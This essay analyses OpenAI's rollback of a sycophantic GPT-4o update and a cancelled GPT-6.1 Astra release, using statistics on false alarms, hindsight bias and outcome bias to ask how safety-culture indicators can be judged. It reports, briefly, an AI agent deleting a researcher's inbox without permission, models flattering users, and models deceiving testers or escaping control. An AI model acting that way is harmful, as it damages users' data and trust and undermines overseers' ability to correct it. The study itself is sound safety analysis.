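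The stakes had also changed in ways that favoured waiting. A delay in September did users little harm because they had received GPT-6 Astra only 25 days before, whereas a bad release could have done a great deal. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, points to an AI agent that deleted a Meta researcher's entire inbox without permission. OpenAI can restore an older model in a day, but doing so would not recover deleted emails.

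OpenAI also had more to lose. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has publicised a bill, introduced in July after the Hugging Face breach, that would require AI companies to be able to shut down their models. Another incident in October would have strengthened the case for the bill just as OpenAI was preparing to sell shares. OpenAI could therefore have decided to cancel even if its priorities had not changed since April 2025.

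Cancelling still hurt OpenAI, which lost an announcement on the eve of its conference and publicly admitted that its newest model was less trustworthy than the one on sale. Pearl concludes that the model was a faulty product and credits OpenAI with not shipping it. That judgment is fair, and it would also have been fair for HH if OpenAI had held that model back.

### Learning, or responding to complaints

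The withdrawal of HH and the report that followed have the same ambiguity.

On the favourable reading, OpenAI learned from the episode. It began the rollback four days after the release started, called the launch a mistake within four more days, and disclosed that its own testers had misgivings. No journalist had yet reported those misgivings, and a company concerned only with its image could have stopped after its first, less detailed statement. OpenAI also kept some of its promises. It tested GPT-5 for sycophancy, and by September 2026 a failed deception test could help stop a launch.

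On the other reading, OpenAI responded because people were laughing at its product. The private emails sent in March had led to no known change in HH.

GG had the same fault as HH, the withdrawn version, but without the same publicity, and OpenAI kept it. The GPT-5 system card explains that OpenAI adjusted the system prompt for the version that stayed in use, and that changes to a prompt have less effect than changes to training. OpenAI therefore fully withdrew the version that users ridiculed and applied the weaker remedy to the milder one. This fits the second reading, but HH was also the worse model, so severity may explain the difference as well as embarrassment does.

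The rollback alone is weak evidence of whether OpenAI learns or acts only under pressure, because either kind of company would probably have withdrawn the update. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company that learns would withdraw a widely mocked update 95% of the time, and one that acts only under pressure would do so 90% of the time. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should then put the chance that OpenAI learns at just over 51%.

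A launch that OpenAI quietly held back would be far more informative. If a learning company had a 50% chance of holding one back at least once in a year, and the other kind had a 5% chance, one confirmed case would raise the same estimate from 50% to about 91%. The case would count only if the metrics were good, testers had doubts and nobody outside the company had complained.

The two readings can also both be true at different times. The NRC strengthened its oversight after Davis-Besse, and few people would call that a failure to learn because a damaged reactor prompted it. What matters is whether the lesson later applies to faults that nobody outside has noticed. Four kinds of internal evidence would help to show this:

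- **Decisions on mixed evidence.** OpenAI could list the launches since May 2025 in which testers had doubts and users in the trial did not, with the outcome of each. Even two or three that it delayed would support the favourable reading.
- **Dates.** If planning documents show that OpenAI had scheduled its unfinished sycophancy tests as a launch check before HH, the rollback only hurried an existing plan. If the work had no date or staff until 28 April, the complaints were probably what moved it.
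- **Conduct after the "Code Orange".** Launch records from the last quarter of 2025 would show whether anyone invoked the promise when it threatened the 5% target. A rule that managers follow only when it costs them nothing says little about their priorities.
- **The alpha phase.** OpenAI may have tried it and found it useless, or never started. A written reason for dropping it would itself be a sign of learning.

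Embedded assessors could ask for all four without seeing a model's weights or training code. Until someone asks, the cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of change than the 2025 rollback, because OpenAI acted before any user had complained about the model.

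## False alarms, hindsight and the limits of one case

Testers said before the launch that HH felt off, and several other indicators would probably have given adverse readings too. That does not show that any of them works, because a tester who dislikes every new model would also have disliked HH.

### Hits and false alarms

An indicator's hit rate is the share of bad launches preceded by an adverse reading, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless launches preceded by one. HH offers a little evidence about hit rates and none about false alarm rates.

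The second figure matters because harmless launches are probably much more common than bad ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of a company's 1,000 launches are bad, and that testers say the model feels off before 16 of those 20, a hit rate of 80%. The value of their remark then depends on how often they also make it before the 980 harmless launches.

| False alarm rate | Remarks before bad launches | Remarks before harmless launches | Chance that a launch is bad after a remark |
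|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 20% | 16 | 196 | 7.5% |
| 50% | 16 | 490 | 3.2% |
| 80% | 16 | 784 | 2% |

The testers notice bad models equally often in every row. But in the last row they complain before 80% of all launches, good or bad, so a manager learns nothing from a complaint. With the 5% threshold from the earlier example of a week's delay, the manager should wait after a complaint in the first two rows and launch in the other two.

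More than 2% of launches may be bad. At least one of GPT-4o's five major updates went wrong. If one in five launches were bad, and testers had a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%, half of their remarks would come before a bad launch. Even when the testers said nothing, the chance of a bad launch would be about 6%. A manager using the 5% threshold would therefore wait a week every time, and the testers' remarks would only help to decide where to look.

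Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its testers say that a model feels off. Lambert writes that "weird models are common" and that it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with one. His example is Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which many programmers considered worse than the version before it because of its hallucinations and odd behaviour, faults that Lambert regards as minor. If a tester had said that Claude 3.7 felt off, the tester would have been right, but releasing the model might still have been the right decision.

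The problem grows with the number of indicators. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before a release. Even with 12 independent indicators, each with a 10% false alarm rate, at least one would give an adverse reading before 72% of harmless launches. After a failure, an investigator can nearly always find an adverse reading and call it the warning.

Some of the most damaging facts about OpenAI's process never changed, so they can't show which launch would go wrong. OpenAI had no blocking check for sycophancy before any of its GPT-4o updates. As a warning about a particular launch, the missing check has a hit rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of 100%. It could still help distinguish between companies if those without such checks have more bad launches, but showing that would take a comparison like the one Morrow and colleagues made between nuclear plants.

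### What one hit proves

The hit rate is uncertain too. Suppose that nobody has any prior view of an indicator's hit rate, *h*, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Then one bad launch happens, and the indicator catches it. The derivation takes two lines:

- The chance of a hit is *h*, so after one hit the probability density of *h* is 2*h*, and the chance that *h* is below any value *x* is *x*².
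- Setting *x*² equal to 0.025 and then to 0.975 gives *x* ≈ 0.16 and *x* ≈ 0.99.

The 95% range for the share of bad launches the indicator catches therefore runs from 0.16 to 0.99. The evidence is consistent with an indicator that misses five bad launches in six or one that misses almost none. The chance that it misses more than half is still 25%. To raise the bottom of the range above 0.8, the indicator would have to catch 16 bad launches in a row, which would take 16 years at one bad GPT-4o update a year.

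Even this is generous, because it assumes that the indicator could have missed. If somebody writes a question after learning about HH and makes sure that OpenAI would have failed it, the hit was certain and gives no information about *h*, so the range stays where it was before the launch, at 0.025 to 0.975.

Studies of famous disasters share this weakness. Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases can show how organisations drift towards failure but "not how often". Organisations that overruled their engineers and avoided disaster rarely leave a public record.

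### How knowing the ending changes the evidence

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on how knowing an event's outcome affects people's judgement. In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as fact, a different one for each group, so three of the four groups read a false outcome.

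Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, which allowed 24 comparisons. In all 24, students who believed an outcome had happened rated it more likely than students who had read only the passage did, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In one version, students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57%.

The outcome students believed in also changed which facts seemed important to them. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on a seven-point scale if they believed the British had won and 4.1 if they believed the Gurkas had.

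Asking people to ignore the outcome did not help much. In the second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it, but their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In the third, 94 students had to guess the answers of others who did not know the outcome, and those who knew it overestimated by 8.7 points. This task is the closest to judging OpenAI's managers, because it requires somebody who knows the outcome to reconstruct the views of people who did not.

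Attempts to replicate the experiments have had mixed results. *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study* (Seda et al., 2025) repeated the second one with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. Pooling all the comparisons gave an effect of 0.12 standard deviations. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failures and one success, in which 890 people showed an effect of 0.60. The two failures have similar titles and almost identical conclusions, so they may be one study counted twice. The evidence for hindsight bias in general is much broader. *Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review, counts more than 800 papers that discuss it, on subjects including medical diagnosis, labour disputes and terrorist attacks. The size of the effect in any one setting is uncertain, but it would be rash to assume that assessors of AI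 companies are immune.

Anyone who writes culture indicators for the April launch today knows that the fault was sycophancy, that the testers were right and that the trial misled OpenAI. The survey question about whether OpenAI would hold a launch if trial users liked a model but testers doubted its personality matches the HH case almost exactly. An assessor in January 2025 might have asked about cyberattacks or leaks of user data instead, and been reassured by the answers. The open question about which faults staff discuss but do not test for is less vulnerable to hindsight, because its author does not need to know which fault will matter.

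The March emails now look like the first sign of a serious problem, but they may have gained importance in the same way as the officers' caution. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian who studied the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor and wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear".

Hindsight also affects witnesses. In a related study, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. Around seven months after HH's release, OpenAI staff were recalling their doubts about it.

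### Judging a decision by its result

People can also judge a decision by its outcome even when they know the exact odds. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. Success would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. Students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in their outcome, successful decisions scored 0.70 points higher.

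Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should take the outcome into account. Seven said no, but still did. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier rating from memory. The effect was larger, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. It was 0.64 among people who said outcomes should not count.

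OpenAI described the launch as "the wrong call" after the outcry. Had users loved HH, most people would probably have considered the same evidence (good test scores, a happy trial group and some vague doubts about tone) a reasonable basis for launching. Criticism of the decision is stronger when it uses only what OpenAI knew on 23 April, such as that it had trained and judged the model on the same kind of ratings.

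Still, the outcome is relevant. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can be fair evidence about a decision when outsiders do not know what the decision-maker knew. OpenAI has not disclosed how strongly its testers objected, and HH's failure is some reason to suspect that they had noticed a lot wrong.

A later experiment in the same paper suggests that people give credit for gathering information even when it cannot affect a decision. In its scenario, a woman has a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her doctor agree to treat it immediately only if the probability reaches 20%. An X-ray detects 80% of cancers and gives false alarms for 20% of healthy patients, so even a positive result raises her chance to only about 17%. The X-ray is costly and somewhat dangerous, and it cannot change the decision. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants gave the doctor who ordered it 11 or 17 and the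 doctor who skipped it −9 or −1, depending on whether the patient turned out to have cancer. Companies that add safety indicators may get the same undeserved credit for surveys and audits that could never stop a launch.

### Safeguards for a fairer test

The simplest protection against hindsight is to fix the questions, and the answers that would count as adverse, before anybody reads about the case. It is too late to do that for HH, but some instruments predate it. The statements in the nuclear survey date from 2010 and the NRC's traits from 2011, so nobody can have shaped them to fit a flattering chatbot. An assessor could still cheat by picking only the ones that OpenAI would have failed, so the whole set should be applied.

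A second safeguard is to have assessors score several launches without knowing how they ended. OpenAI, or an embedded evaluator, could prepare a file on each launch containing only what existed the day before release. Anyone in the field would recognise HH, so the assessors would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from aviation or nuclear inspection.

GPT-4o's five updates are too few for a useful test, which would have to include later models or launches by other companies. An assessor who guesses has a 20% chance of picking one bad launch among five, but only a one in 45 chance of picking both bad launches among ten.

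Most of the files should describe launches that went well, because false alarms can only occur in those. Even a perfect record on a few such launches is weak evidence. If OpenAI's testers had no doubts about any of the other four updates, and all four were harmless, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 52%, by the same method as before.

When a company cancels a launch because of a warning, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody learns what users would have experienced, so the warning can't be counted as a hit or a false alarm. Companies could partly fix this by continuing to test the withheld version.

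OpenAI could also learn without waiting for failures. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) discusses how organisations can learn from rare events by examining them in more detail or by simulating the experience. Close study of HH is an example of the first approach. To simulate the experience, OpenAI could train some candidate models with deliberate faults, mix them with sound ones and ask testers to judge them all without saying which are faulty. Twenty candidates would produce more information about hit rates and false alarm rates than several years of real launches. However, staff can only plant faults that somebody has already thought of.

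### Which launches were the bad ones

These calculations assume that people agree on which launches failed. Nearly everyone agrees that HH did, but GG was also sycophantic, and OpenAI kept it in service. The same facts about the testers lead to different scores depending on whether an assessor counts GG as a failure. Nobody has reported whether the testers had doubts about GG, so the table covers both possibilities.

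| | GG counts as a bad launch | GG counts as acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Testers had doubts about GG | Two hits | One hit, one false alarm |
| Testers had no doubts about GG | One hit, one miss | One hit, one correct silence |

Published accounts disagree on this classification. *M-CARE* (2026), a collection of AI failures written up in the style of medical case reports, says that GPT-4o was "not pathologically sycophantic" before the update and became so because of it. That would make GG acceptable. But the case report draws on OpenAI's public communications, and its claim is hard to reconcile with Altman's complaint about the last couple of updates or with the scores of the November 2024 version.

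Not everyone agrees that HH was a bad launch. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a ChatGPT user who thought that the April release "maintained objectivity" and that the versions after May were the overly agreeable ones. One user's memory is weak evidence, and it is not certain which version they meant. Lambert raises the more serious possibility that HH was a far better assistant for most purposes and bad only for personal reflection and debate. If so, calling the launch bad is a judgement about whose interests count most, and a company could judge differently without being careless.

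Public anger is also a poor measure of harm. HH counts as a failure because people noticed the flattery and mocked it. A launch that made a few thousand vulnerable users worse off might never attract attention. An assessor would then class it as harmless, and a tester who had objected to it would be blamed for a false alarm. Assessors could reduce this problem by choosing an outcome measure in advance, such as a set increase in sycophancy over a fixed reference model, and applying it to every launch whether or not anybody complained.

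### From flattery to catastrophic risk

Many people who care about safety culture at AI companies are worried about much worse things than flattery, such as models that help make biological weapons or escape human control. People disagree about whether HH is informative about those risks, and both sides have a reasonable case.

The first argument for carrying the lesson over is that the same company makes both kinds of decision under the same commercial pressure. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail that found signs of normalized deviance in all of these industries, which suggests that the habit does not depend on the technology. *Unsafe at any AUC* likewise argues that social, political and economic factors kept people from acting on well-known hazards before many disasters. But that paper rejects discussions of risk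 from hypothetical future AI because they draw attention away from how real systems fail. It supports applying lessons from space shuttles to today's chatbots, but would not readily support extending them to a superintelligence.

The argument also has a technical version. The day before the rollback, Adler told Fortune he was concerned that OpenAI had released a model whose goals plainly differed from those the company intended. He later wrote that the episode made him fear that preventing AI misbehaviour might be "way harder than today's world can manage". HH was a comparatively easy case, because the fault was visible to anybody who chatted with the model, researchers had published tests for it, and a delay would have done little harm. A company that misses such a fault has little claim to trust on harder cases.

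However, OpenAI reviewed the two kinds of risk through different processes. It wrote that for the frontier risks it is aware of, it has "extensive evaluation and testing in place before launch". OpenAI could be casual about a chatbot's tone and still be strict about biological weapons. Lambert also rejects the idea that OpenAI made ChatGPT flattering on purpose. He bases this on conversations with people who train model behaviour at several companies, for whom he says increasing user retention "isn't remotely on their radar", and he calls the episode a simple training and evaluation error. If he is right, HH is weaker evidence about priorities than it seems, although the employees who described the role of return visits give some reason to doubt him.

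The indicators may not carry over to other kinds of risk, even if the culture does. Expert testers noticed the problem with HH because its manner was wrong, but a model that can help with a cyberattack, or that deceives its testers, may have a pleasant manner. A high hit rate for "felt off" on personality problems would therefore be almost no evidence that the same feeling would reveal hidden dangers.

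A company could reasonably tolerate far more false alarms about catastrophic risks than about tone. Suppose that one launch in 10,000 would cause a catastrophe, and an indicator again has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%. After an adverse reading, the chance of catastrophe is about one in 2,500. Nearly every alarm would be false, but a week's delay would still be worthwhile if the catastrophe were more than 2,500 times as harmful as the delay, which is plausible for anything that kills thousands of people. In practice, though, staff who hear thousands of false alarms tend to stop listening, and a manager under pressure to ship can point to a long record of harmless launches.

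The largest difference is the feedback. OpenAI learned within days that HH was faulty and could quickly restore an older model. When the failure is flattery, a company can therefore discover that its indicators are bad, fix them and try again. Barkett and colleagues warn that a sufficiently large AI failure might be neither recoverable nor clear enough to learn from. A company may have to find out whether its indicators are bad before such a failure happens, using planted faults and near misses such as the Hugging Face breach.
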